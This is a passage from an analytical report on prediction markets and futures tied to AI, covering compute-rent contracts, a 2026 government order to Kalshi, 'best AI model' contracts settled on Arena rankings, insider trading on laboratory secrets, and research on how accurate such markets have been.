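Approval would not guarantee a working market. Citing a 1984 study of futures markets by the economist Dennis Carlton, the CFTC says a commodity needs fungibility (one unit is as good as another), standardisation, and enough trading. The almond futures mentioned earlier lacked a standard product and speculators, even though almonds were California's most valuable crop. Compute is even harder to standardise than almonds, because faster chips replace older ones every two years.

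The oil industry overcame this problem. Roberts recalls that there was no agreed standard barrel when the price shocks of the 1970s made airlines and hauliers want protection. Traders took years to settle on Brent and West Texas Intermediate as benchmarks. A refinery using another crude could then hedge with one of these, because oil prices tend to move together. Nobody can establish from less than a year of index data whether the rents of different chips move together closely enough for similar hedging.

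The energy company Enron tried to trade broadband capacity, which is closer to compute because, like a GPU-hour, it is lost if nobody uses it. That market failed. Enron's electricity trading did much more damage. According to Transformer, Enron's traders gained influence over physical supply, engineered shortages and profited from the higher prices, contributing to a crisis in which California's wholesale electricity costs rose by 800%. Compute futures on a regulated exchange would be safer in one respect, because a clearing house stands between the two sides and collects collateral to ensure that the loser can pay. But collateral would not stop the owner of many chips from holding some back to raise the index.

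The traditional warning about new futures markets is onions, whose futures Congress banned in 1958, three years after two traders cornered the Chicago market. Wong and Graham (2026), in *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test*, cite both onions and interest rates as precedents for the new indexes. CME listed pork belly futures in 1961 and dropped them in 2011, by which time people ate bacon all year round and its price had become more predictable. An H100 contract could lose its purpose sooner, because the chip will be about seven years old by September 2029, the last month that CME planned to list.

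Darrell Duffie, the Stanford professor who sees only a narrow role for Kalshi, expects the large exchanges to succeed. He told Roberts that a successful futures market needs a huge base of private and institutional customers, and that CME and ICE are best designed to serve one. He also expects companies to make heavy use of swaps, which are private contracts between two parties, with big banks handling most of them. His forecast of who will carry the risk seems sound, but if the largest hedges are private swaps, the banks will have the best information about expected rents and the public will see only what passes through the exchanges.

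### The order to Kalshi

On 15 September 2026, Albergotti and Hoffman reported in Semafor that the administration had ordered Kalshi to scrap its "AI price tracker" over national security concerns. According to the article's web address, the order came from the Commerce Department and concerned a "compute futures product". Less than a month before the report, the CFTC had praised markets for revealing information about AI.

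The two descriptions best fit Kalshi's forward curves, which it had promoted as a foundation for compute derivatives. The event contracts behind the curves are a separate product, and an order to take down a chart would not in itself stop people from trading them, but the order may have been broader. It is also unclear from the public record what remained available afterwards. On 29 September, Trading Technologies still listed the forward curves among Kalshi's products and did not mention an order.

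The order's legal basis is also unclear. National security is a reason to act, but the department would still need the legal authority to do so. Commerce administers export controls, while the CFTC has the power to set the terms of exchange-traded contracts. Because the order came from Commerce, it is somewhat more likely to have concerned published data than the contracts themselves, but this is an inference. It is also unclear how Kalshi answered the department, though it did not abandon the business, since five weeks later it was publicly arguing for contracts on individual chips.

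There may be a precedent from the same summer. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an article on the little-known news site The Standing, reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, to stop publishing its evaluations. Companies would still submit models, but the results would go mostly to national-security agencies. If that account is right, officials had already decided once that information about AI was more valuable when fewer people had it.

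### If a price is informative enough to be sensitive

The trading record gives little support for treating the order as official confirmation that compute prices are informative. Kalshi's curves were nearly flat, and its contracts typically missed the final rent by about 10% with two days to go. Officials may have been thinking of what a bigger market could reveal later, or they may have been cautious.

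From such a curve, a foreign government might infer a large training run if expected B200 rents rose suddenly, although rents can rise for several reasons and the price alone doesn't show which. A gap between expected rents in different countries might show how well an export rule was working. Current rents also remain easy to find, because Ornn publishes its index on Bloomberg terminals and anyone with a cloud account can ask for a quote. Removing the forward curve therefore protects a secret only if traders know something that current rents don't already reflect. Without that extra information, the curve would also have been of little use to a university or a lender.

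If officials withdraw a price once it seems to reveal something important, the prices left in public will be those they considered harmless. The risk of cancellation would also give traders less reason to do research. Suppose an analyst can spend $10,000 on a study of chip deliveries and expects to earn $12,000 by trading on it. A 20% chance that the government will cancel the contract and refund everyone before it pays out would reduce the expected earnings to $9,600, which is less than the study costs. The CFTC has asked what exchanges should disclose to customers about a "geopolitically sensitive commodity", and the possibility of cancellation would be an obvious thing to include.

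A government would lose little if a public forecast disappeared, because it can ask cloud companies for their rental prices and keep the answers to itself. The university team and the safety funder's grantees would lose more because they don't have that option, and they are the kind of renter the AI Action Plan was supposed to help.

CME's futures would make the conflict much more serious. Kalshi's curves covered a year and were based on a few hundred thousand dollars, whereas CME proposes to quote rents three years ahead and hopes the largest AI companies will trade on them. If expected rents are too sensitive to publish, CME's prices would be even more sensitive. But an exchange can hardly keep its prices secret, because buyers and sellers have to see a price before they can agree on it.

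## What trading in contracts on AI models and companies has shown

Traders have put far more money into contracts on AI companies and their models than into contracts on compute. Kalshi's GPU contracts had drawn $4.4 million in total by late July 2026. In June alone, people traded $22.3 million of Polymarket contracts on which company had the best AI model, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026).

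These contracts cover which company or model ranks first on a given date, when a product comes out, what a company is worth or earns, and what governments do about AI. The examples below use figures from DeFi Rate, Struct, Armani, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* and Celtic (2026), in *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026*. The browser figure comes from a data firm's search for suspicious bets, so it is a minimum.

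| Subject | Example | Amount traded | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Company with the best model at the end of October 2026 | $4.24 million | Final total |
| Ranking | Company with the best model at the end of 2026 | $8.7 million | 14 August |
| Release | Launch of OpenAI's web browser | At least $309,486 | Before launch |
| Value | Nvidia as the world's largest company on 30 June | $3.33 million | June |
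| Value | Anthropic's valuation when it first sells shares to the public | $319,365 | 4 November |
| Revenue | Nvidia's data-centre revenue and gross margin, and Broadcom's AI revenue | $124,000 | 19 August |
| Law | A moratorium on AI data centres before 2027 | $132,000 | June |

### How users' votes settle a "best AI" contract

Polymarket's monthly contract depends on Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into scores like the Elo ratings of chess players. On the standard Elo scale, if one model scores *d* points more than another, the share of votes it should win against that model is

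1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

In mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points and another Google model, Argon, had 1,522, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). With a four-point lead, Carbon should win 50.6% of votes between the two. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was in 24th place, 41 points behind Carbon, but users comparing those two models should still prefer Kimi about 44% of the time.

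IT之家 treats differences within the margin of error as ties, but a contract must have a winner. At noon Eastern time on 31 December, Polymarket will check which company's model ranks first. If two companies tie, the one with the higher unrounded score wins, and if those scores are also equal, the one whose name comes first alphabetically wins. Kalshi will check the same ranking two hours earlier, and its contracts name a model rather than a company. A trader who correctly predicts that Google will lead can therefore lose on Kalshi by picking the wrong Google model. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed came first, so everyone still holding a "yes" contract lost.

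Users' preferences are also a poor measure of what a model can do. Few visitors can tell whether a difficult proof is correct, and they may reward a longer or better-formatted reply. Arena's style control adjusts for length and formatting, but both venues use the ranking without it. On 13 October, 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reported that traders gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance of having the month's best model. The next day First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, announced that its best result had come from ProofCouncil, a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The traders may still have been right, since they were betting on which model users would prefer.

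Traders seem to have judged that contest well. They put Google's chance at 70% and Anthropic's at 23%, and Google won. Anthropic had won every month from February to September, so anyone who named the previous winner would have been wrong. But that method would have been right in 12 of the 14 months from September 2025 to October 2026, and a trader who also looked at the current leaderboard would presumably have done better. By 24 November, with less than a week to go, Google's price was 97.25 cents, which added little to what readers could learn from the leaderboard.

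The short horizon makes even a good forecast hard to use. A company that signs a one-year deal with a model provider cares about price, reliability and performance on its own tasks for the whole year. Knowing which model will be slightly more popular on the last day of this month doesn't help it much. A ranking is also of limited use to a ministry that needs to know how capable the models are, because it shows only which is ahead. Google could come first whether every model improved greatly that month or none did.

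Contracts with later dates have the same weakness. The year-end contract also settles on Arena and breaks any remaining tie alphabetically, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*. Some of its options are thinly traded. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* (2026) shows xAI at 3 cents in late July, with about $1,000 traded in a day. Another contract depends on the highest Arena score that any model reaches by the end of the year, and had drawn $89,000 from 378 traders by May, according to Struct's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*. Arena scores models by comparing them with one another, so a higher score means that a model beats its rivals more often, not that it has reached a fixed level of ability.

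### What a better contract would need

When Schwarz judged AI contracts too poor to guide a decision, he was mainly discussing bets on which laboratories would have the top models, where he counted about $25 million of trading. In Asterisk, he objected to Kalshi's weekly deadlines and to the use of Arena, which he said AI experts do not consider a credible measure. He thought better contracts might still appear, because many people would want good forecasts of new technology.

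Schwarz's total is surprisingly low. By DeFi Rate's count, Polymarket's monthly contracts alone drew $110 million between August 2025 and February 2026. Schwarz may have counted fewer contracts or measured volume differently. His judgment doesn't depend on the total, because more betting on Arena's rankings would not make them a better measure of ability. High volume also doesn't always make a market more informative. According to Accrue, $7.5 million of the $29.0 million traded on January's contract was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Meituan was never a serious contender, and trading on it added little information about who would win. Trading has since fallen, and October's total was 88% below the December 2025 peak of $36.3 million.

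Kalshi has moved some way towards what Schwarz wanted. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a contract on which company will lead LiveBench's coding ranking on 31 December 2026. LiveBench regularly rewrites its programming tasks so that models cannot succeed by memorising the answers. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, two points ahead of OpenAI's best model, and buyers were offering nearly 60 cents for Anthropic. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. By the panel's estimate, a "no" contract on Anthropic, which cost about 40 cents, was worth 65 cents. Both companies have since released newer models, so the result will be a reasonable test of whether traders gave too much weight to the August ranking.

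The panel gave a 9.5% chance that a company Kalshi had not listed would finish first, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. That was a realistic possibility, since a model from the unlisted firm Abacus.AI was in fifth place. Like Arena's contracts, these are about which company will be first, not how good the winner will be.

A contract meant to forecast ability should name a fixed set of tasks, an organisation that will run the test, a budget, and a date at least a year away. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides most of these. It uses 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026, all from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove a conjecture in the proof-checking language Lean, for at most $300 and without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and four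 other systems solved none.

An exchange could list a contract on whether any system will solve at least 20 of the 68 by 1 December 2027 under those conditions. Adding thresholds of 5, 10 and 40 would give a probability distribution, as Kalshi's ladders do for rents. A research funder could use it to learn something about how quickly AI is improving at hard reasoning, but would still have to judge how mathematical ability relates to the risks it cares about.

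The hardest part would be choosing a test that is still informative when the contract settles. First Proof gave five systems ten new research problems in October, and ProofCouncil solved nine, two more than in the previous round. A contract on whether some system will solve nine of ten by late 2027 would trade at close to $1, and its price could hardly respond to further progress. On a much harder test, two systems can differ greatly in ability and both score zero. An exchange has to pick the difficulty a year in advance, so it already needs a rough forecast of what traders are supposed to predict.

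Fixed problems also become less useful over time, because later models may learn published solutions in training. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their controlled tests don't solve this. New problems avoid it, but nobody can be sure that each year's set is equally hard. Spending can also affect scores. In First Proof's test, GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36, while ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. Without a spending limit, a contract's outcome might therefore depend on how much somebody was willing to pay. With a limit of $300, a fall in the price of computation would raise the score even if the models stayed the same.

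### What companies are worth and whether AI pays

Most trading in company contracts has been on valuations. By 19 August, people had traded $230 million of contracts on AI companies' valuations, but only $124,000 on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and gross margin and Broadcom's AI revenue. Armani argues that the revenue and margin contracts are the ones that would show whether the industry's spending is working.

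The contrast of more than 1,800 to one is real, but the smaller contracts would only partly answer the question. Nvidia's revenue is what other companies spend on its chips, and it can keep rising for years before anyone finds out whether those chips earn back what they cost. Armani himself notes that chipmakers invest in AI developers that then buy their products. A lender to a data centre would learn more from contracts on what customers pay for AI services. The Information's *How Kalshi Is Spinning Up New Markets for Big Investors* reports that Kalshi is developing contracts to help funds and companies protect themselves against losses, and these buyers might have more use for revenue contracts than current traders do.

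A valuation contract adds little information to the share price of a listed company, but it can be informative about a private company, which has no public share price. On 4 November, a buyer could get "yes" on an Anthropic valuation between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion for 68.3 cents, or "no" for 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents, so the midpoint for "yes" was 65.5 cents. The average valuation implied by all seven ranges, calculated in the same way as the mean rent from a ladder, was about $1.69 trillion.

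Readers can use such contracts to judge how much a political decision matters. Earlier in 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which many people saw as an attempt to punish the company. The probability that its valuation would exceed $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. A ministry could take this as evidence that the measure did little damage, but it could also mean that traders expected a court to overturn the measure, which Astral Codex Ten gives as part of the explanation. If so, the ministry can't use the price to estimate what the measure would have done if it had lasted.

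Prices are even harder to interpret when the event is vague. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) told investors that real-money bets implied a 94% chance of the AI trade holding up until January. The article didn't say what counted as a burst. South Korea's main share index, more than half of which was made up of two memory-chip makers, had fallen by a third in July, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that would count.

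### When a withdrawn model comes back

Contracts on government action attract less money, but one came close to informing a real decision. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and a related model to comply with a US government order. Businesses with products built on Fable 5 had to decide whether to wait or switch to a competitor. Four days later, Briefs (2026) reported that Kalshi's traders put the chance of the model returning at 58% before 1 July and 74% by 10 July. Polymarket's traders put the chance of a return for US customers by 1 July at 67%. A company that could manage without the model for four weeks had some reason to wait.

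Anthropic restored the model on 1 July. Going by the wording in Briefs, Polymarket's forecast was right and scored 0.11, while Kalshi's forecast for "before 1 July" missed by a day and scored 0.34. Traders on the two venues may have had nearly the same expectations, so comparing the venues' accuracy on this event would mostly measure how each set its deadline.

Prices for the same event can also differ between exchanges. Prediction Hunt's *Anthropic Equity Stake Odds Drop to 23%* reported that in June, traders put the chance of the US government taking a stake in Anthropic at 26% on Kalshi and 20% on Polymarket. If the rules matched, someone could have bought "yes" on Polymarket and "no" on Kalshi for about 94 cents and been sure of receiving $1. Fees, different rules or a shortage of contracts at those prices could explain why the gap remained. Anyone who uses either price as a probability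 has to allow for an error of at least six percentage points.

### Trading on a laboratory's secrets

Unlike rents, release dates are decisions that a few people make in private. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* excerpts a February 2026 Wired article, which reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades. Semafor reported that OpenAI had recently changed its policy to ban such bets explicitly. It contacted more than 100 companies and found that few had any explicit rule.

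Other traders besides the employee may have used inside information. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the right outcome. Another new account bet in November 2023 that Sam Altman would return as chief executive, made more than $16,000, and never traded again. None of this proves that the traders had inside information. A search for new accounts that made large, successful bets will also find some lucky people, and one person can own several accounts. Still, it is hard to explain by luck why 13 new accounts made the same bet within two days.

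Prosecutors have since charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that he used the company's unpublished data on popular searches to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The complaint, unsealed in May 2026, alleges that he risked $2.75 million in seven weeks. His bets concerned search trends rather than AI models, but an employee who knew a model's release date could have done the same thing, and the same charges would presumably apply. In September, Tupikova (2026) reported a similar case at an accounting firm, in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*.

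Employers have begun to restrict how their staff use prediction markets. Seagate, which makes data storage, named Polymarket and Kalshi in a ban on staff speculating about the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported that Apple restricted its employees' trading in November. The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets* describes one bank's policy that exempts sport and entertainment, so staff can still bet on the subjects where their professional knowledge is least useful to others.

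Kalshi says it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes how Kalshi's staff search employment records and social media for links between a suspicious trader and an event. *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Kalshi announced in June that it would also require employment information for some bets. This should stop careless employees from trading, but it will do less to stop a friend or spouse who trades for them. Polymarket's main site, where the suspicious OpenAI trades took place, records every trade publicly but under pseudonyms. Investigators can trace the trades, but usually after the price has moved.

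### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Robin Hanson thinks insiders should trade, because the purpose of a market is to inform decisions. "You want them trading", he told Fortune, as Hong (2026) recalls in *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*. An engineer who knows the release schedule would make the price more accurate, as would a broker who knows that a chip delivery will be late. A start-up that saw the price could then postpone a competing launch. The exchanges once courted insiders as a source of "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Kalshi now opposes insider trading in both its rules and its public statements.

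Some evidence suggests that informed trading is common. Hong cites a study by the law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir in which the bets won nearly 70% of the time and the traders made an estimated $143 million. The profit is stronger evidence than the win rate, because anyone can win 70% of their bets by buying contracts at 70 cents, but they would not make money that way.

Other traders supplied that profit, and they can leave. Suppose that outsiders put the chance of a release at 30%, and that one trader in five knows the answer. The other four buy or sell at random. If the release is going to happen, the next order is a purchase of "yes" with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.6, and if it isn't, with probability 0.4. A market maker who has just received such an order should therefore put the chance of a release at

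(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%.

After a sale, the same reasoning gives 22%. To break even, the market maker has to charge buyers 39 cents and pay sellers 22, a spread of 17 cents. If only one trader in twenty were an insider, the spread would be about 4 cents. A wide spread drives away the people who trade for fun, which raises the share of insiders and widens the spread further. Eventually the insiders have nobody left to trade with, and readers lose the information that Hanson hoped to give them. A sponsor could keep the market going by covering the market maker's losses, but would then be paying employees to reveal their employer's secrets.

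Some of those secrets deserve protection. The law firm Littler advises employers to watch for large price swings, which may show that confidential information has leaked. Competitors can watch for them too. The harm can go well beyond business. Prosecutors accuse a US soldier of betting on the raid against Venezuela's president, and he has pleaded not guilty. A bet like that might have warned the target if it had moved the price enough. Trading by a laboratory's staff could also alert the public to a failed safety test that the laboratory had kept quiet about. But the price would not reveal what had gone wrong, and a regulator with the power to demand the test results would learn much more.

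Insiders may also be able to cause the event they bet on. Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races, which a candidate can lose on purpose. Suppose a manager at a laboratory holds 20,000 "yes" contracts, bought at 40 cents, on a model's release by Friday. The manager makes $12,000 if the model is released in time and loses $8,000 if the release slips to Monday. The manager therefore has a reason to release the model before the safety testers have finished, and someone holding "no" contracts has a reason to delay it by finding another bug. Outsiders could also manipulate Arena's rankings, because anyone who learned to recognise Google's models by their style could vote for them.

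How much this matters depends on how far away the event is. Schwarz points out that many markets that seem to produce new information only make private information public, and that insiders probably have much better information on most short-term questions. A few people at OpenAI knew when the browser would launch, and outsiders gained little from finding out two days early. Nobody knows how many of the 68 Erdős problems an AI system will have solved by December 2027, but an engineer who has seen early results from an unreleased model would have a better estimate than other people. A research funder would benefit if the market price reflected that estimate, but a company rule that bans staff from all trading on AI would prevent this.

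## How accurate and how useful better-studied prediction markets have been

Few long-running AI contracts have settled, so most of the evidence on how reliable their prices are comes from markets on other subjects. Researchers have compared prices with inflation figures, car sales and thousands of other outcomes. Some have also deliberately distorted prices to see how long the error would last. How well this evidence applies to an AI contract depends on how closely the contract resembles those studied.

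### Kalshi against economists and futures traders

The most encouraging results concern the US economy. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff working paper, compared Kalshi's prices with three established forecasts. The first is the Bloomberg consensus, which summarises economists' predictions shortly before an official statistic comes out. The second comes from futures on the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the Fed steers, and shows the average rate that traders expect. The third is the New York Fed's survey of market professionals, conducted about every six weeks.

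A ladder of Kalshi contracts yields both an average and a most likely value. These were the average errors, in percentage points, on the day of the announcement:

| Quantity | Established forecast | Kalshi's average | Kalshi's most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 (Bloomberg) | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation, without food and energy | 0.070 (Bloomberg) | 0.070 | 0.070 |
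| Unemployment rate | 0.109 (Bloomberg) | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.010 (futures) | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi predicted headline inflation better than Bloomberg did, and core inflation and unemployment about equally well. They made 18 comparisons across the three statistics, using different summaries of Kalshi's prices and different measures of error. Three comparisons, all on headline inflation, favoured Kalshi at the 10% significance level, and none favoured Bloomberg. If the two sources were equally good, chance would produce about two significant differences among 18 tests. The data start in 2022, and the paper gives no count of announcements. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so four years would provide 32 meetings and fewer than 50 releases of each monthly statistic.

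The perfect score on interest rates is less impressive than it looks. It depends on one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were unsure whether the Fed would cut by a quarter or a half point. Kalshi's prices correctly favoured the half point. Had the Fed cut by a quarter point, Kalshi's average error over 32 meetings would have been about 0.008 percentage points, nearly as large as the futures' error. The comparison also favours Kalshi because it sets Kalshi's most likely value against the futures' average. If everyone gives a 96% chance to no change and 4% to a quarter-point cut, and the Fed does nothing, the average is 0.01 points too low while the most likely value is exactly right. Kalshi's average had the same error as the futures.

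Kalshi seems to match good forecasts and update faster. About 150 days before a Fed meeting, its error in forecasting interest rates was very similar to that of the professionals in the New York Fed's survey. The survey is out of date within days, whereas Kalshi's prices keep moving. For example, the implied chance of a rate cut in July 2025 rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors and fell again after a strong employment report. Kalshi also gives probabilities for unemployment and economic growth, which no other financial market covers.

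Traders in AI contracts have fewer outside forecasts to rely on. Anyone trading inflation on the day of the announcement can look up the Bloomberg consensus first, so matching it takes little skill. A trader in H200 rents can look up Ornn's index but has no established survey of forecasters. Interest-rate contracts also trade far more, with volume for one September meeting close to 100 million, about twenty times the total for all of Kalshi's GPU contracts by late July 2026. Kalshi's prices were typically within a tenth of a point on inflation, but about 10% off on chip rents two days before closing.

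Two of the paper's technical findings do apply to building a forward curve. Forecasts based on the last trade were more reliable than those based on the midpoint between bid and ask, because wide spreads on unlikely outcomes distorted the midpoints. Building the distribution outwards from the most likely outcome also helped, because it kept old prices at the edges from affecting the middle. On a GPU ladder, however, the last trade may be days old, and spreads may be wide even on the most likely outcomes.

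The prices were also slightly biased. Low inflation and low unemployment happened somewhat more often than the prices implied, which we would expect if some buyers were hedging against bad times. Hedging by AI laboratories could bias prediction markets on compute prices in the same way.

### Overpriced long shots, and what volume adds

Inflation contracts are a small part of what Kalshi lists. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, from Kalshi's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They used daily prices from the last ten days of each market. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and prices became more accurate as markets neared their close. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. Buyers lost over 60% of their money on average on contracts priced at 10 cents or less, and made a small profit on those above 50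 cents.

Gamblers at racetracks show the same pattern, which economists call favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the profits on "yes" contracts:

average profit in cents = −1.736 + 0.034 × price in cents.

If prices were unbiased, both numbers would be zero. At a price of 5 cents, the line implies an average loss of about 1.6 cents, so such events happen about 3.4% of the time. It implies a true chance of about 29% at 30 cents and about 96.5% at 95 cents. This bias therefore makes little difference when a mid-range price is read as a probability, but a 5-cent price overstates the chance by almost half.

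Traders have little to gain by correcting this bias. A trader could buy "no" at 95 cents and expect to gain about 1.6 cents, of which Kalshi's fee at the time took a fifth. A trader who managed to take the entire "no" side of a contract with the median $8,982 staked would expect to make about $110, in return for finding the contract and risking more than $8,500 on it. The study's explanation for the bias is that traders disagree and slightly overestimate small probabilities. The bias was weaker in early 2025 than in the year before, and Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that it will keep shrinking.

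For AI contracts, the bias matters most at the ends of a ladder and for events that few people expect. In August, traders gave a 5% chance that the rent for a B200 would be below $3.50 at the end of the year. Applying Kalshi's line would lower that to between 3% and 4%, but this is a rough correction because the contract was on Polymarket and had months to run. Bürgi and colleagues cite an earlier study of the exchange InTrade in which long shots were overpriced only when the contracts had well over ten days left. The explanation was the delay before traders are paid, which is an even greater problem for a contract on an AI milestone in 2031. A ministry using these markets to judge the risk of an unlikely disaster would be relying on the least reliable part of the price scale.

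The sample also leaves out the kind of contract that is common in compute, because it excludes anything with less than $1,000 of trading or a final spread above 20 cents. The contract on H100 rents in May, with $46 of trading, would have been excluded for low volume, and a B200 contract with a bid of 10 cents and an ask of 87 would be excluded for its spread. So the finding that prices are broadly informative is weak evidence about contracts like these.

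More trading doesn't seem to eliminate the bias. Bürgi and colleagues divided the contracts into five groups by volume and found the bias in every group. It was strongest in the least-traded group, where the slope was 0.045, compared with 0.032 in the most-traded group.

Schwarz looked at volume more directly in an article for Asterisk. He started with about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to early March 2026, plus a sample of older ones. He removed sport, cryptocurrency, entertainment and other categories he considered useless, then used his company's AI tools to sort the rest by what someone might learn from them. That left 6,797 potentially useful markets, of which 5,703 had settled. He measured their accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

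Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, he found no statistically significant link between trading volume and accuracy. He suggests that popular short markets attract people who know little about the subject, or that a few people with thousands of dollars each can produce high volume on their own.

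Even the result for long markets may partly reflect how easy the questions were. A contract on a contender with almost no chance, such as Meituan in the contest for the best AI model, can attract millions of dollars and will score almost perfectly at a price of one cent. If popular markets contain more contracts like that, they will look more accurate even if the extra trading adds no information. Schwarz recognises that questions differ in difficulty and tried to compare similar markets on the same platform.

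His figures also cast doubt on whether growth alone will improve forecasts. The useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 and then stopped improving. Their median volume fell from $81,000 around the 2024 US election to $42,000 in early 2026. For AI, the 90-day result gives some reason to prefer heavily traded year-end contracts to thinly traded ones, but no reason to trust a weekly or monthly contract on which model is best just because millions of dollars have been traded on it.

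### Markets inside companies

Companies have run markets for their own staff on questions that managers wanted answered. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied three of the largest. Google invited all its employees to trade on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Ford asked staff with relevant expertise to predict weekly sales and the appeal of possible car features. Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and building materials, invited 58 people to trade on commodity prices, the economy and politics.

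The Ford test is the most convincing because the market competed with a serious forecast, which Ford's experts produce and the company uses to plan parts purchases and production. The market covered six vehicle models for 13 weeks. Just before the experts issued their forecast, the market's mean squared error was 25% lower than theirs, which corresponds to a typical error about 13% smaller. With so few observations, the difference could easily be luck (the p-value was 0.104). But most of the traders had not seen the experts' forecast and so could not have copied it, whereas traders on Kalshi can copy the Bloomberg consensus.

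Google and Koch had no formal forecasts to compare with the markets' prices. Instead, experts chose ranges they considered equally likely for a quantity such as the number of new Gmail users. The markets' early prices predicted the results better than those ranges did, although a product manager setting a few ranges may think less carefully about them than Ford's forecasters did about their forecasts.

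Google staff who traded in the company's markets at first overrated outcomes that were good for Google. An earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that they did so more on days when Google's shares were rising. The biases in Google's markets and in Ford's sales markets disappeared by the end of the sample, as experienced and successful traders bet against them and less skilled traders left.

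The Google data also help show whether insiders at a laboratory would make a market's price more accurate. Members of a project's team and their friends made 10% of the trades. They tended to take the optimistic side, and on average they broke even. Engineers who had worked at headquarters for longer were less optimistic and earned more. A researcher building a new model may therefore be a worse judge of its release date than a colleague outside the project, even if the researcher isn't trying to please managers.

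Cowgill and Zitzewitz give two examples of managers acting on the prices. In one, a senior Google executive told a company meeting that the company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a leader for an important new team, and that the betting on this goal had been "extremely harsh". Management changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter. The prices may have helped, but six failures in a row would have worried most executives even without a market.

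Ford's decision is easier to connect to a price. The company said in 2011 that trading in its features market had led it to drop a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner from its plans. The market was badly calibrated, since it overpriced everything trading below about 70 cents. But because its errors were all optimistic, someone who knew the direction of the bias could still use a low price as evidence against a feature, whose prospects were even worse than the price implied.

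An AI laboratory could copy this design fairly closely. It might ask its staff whether safety tests will be finished by the planned release date, or how many GPU-hours a project will need. A few dozen people can be enough, since 57 of the 58 people Koch invited to its market took part, making an average of 220 trades each. Secrecy would be an obstacle, and Google left some projects out of its markets for that reason. The prices would also stay inside the company, so this evidence is of little use to a university or a lender that can see only the public contracts.

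Keeping people interested is another difficulty. When Schwarz set up Google's current market in 2020, he filled it with entertaining questions to attract users, as the organisers of the company's 2005 market had done. In Asterisk, he describes the trials at Google, Microsoft and several intelligence agencies as small and of mixed success. Hanson has disputed the claim that the corporate markets worked, on the grounds that the companies discontinued them.

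### How long a false price lasts

If people start to act on a price, somebody may want to manipulate it. A data-centre owner seeking a loan, for example, would like the lender to see an upward-sloping forward curve. In 2006 Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested such manipulation in a laboratory market by giving some traders an incentive to push the price up. This did not make prices less accurate, because the other traders allowed for the manipulation. Hanson and Oprea later argued that manipulators can even help, because the money they lose, like the money Kyle's noise traders lose, rewards others for becoming informed.

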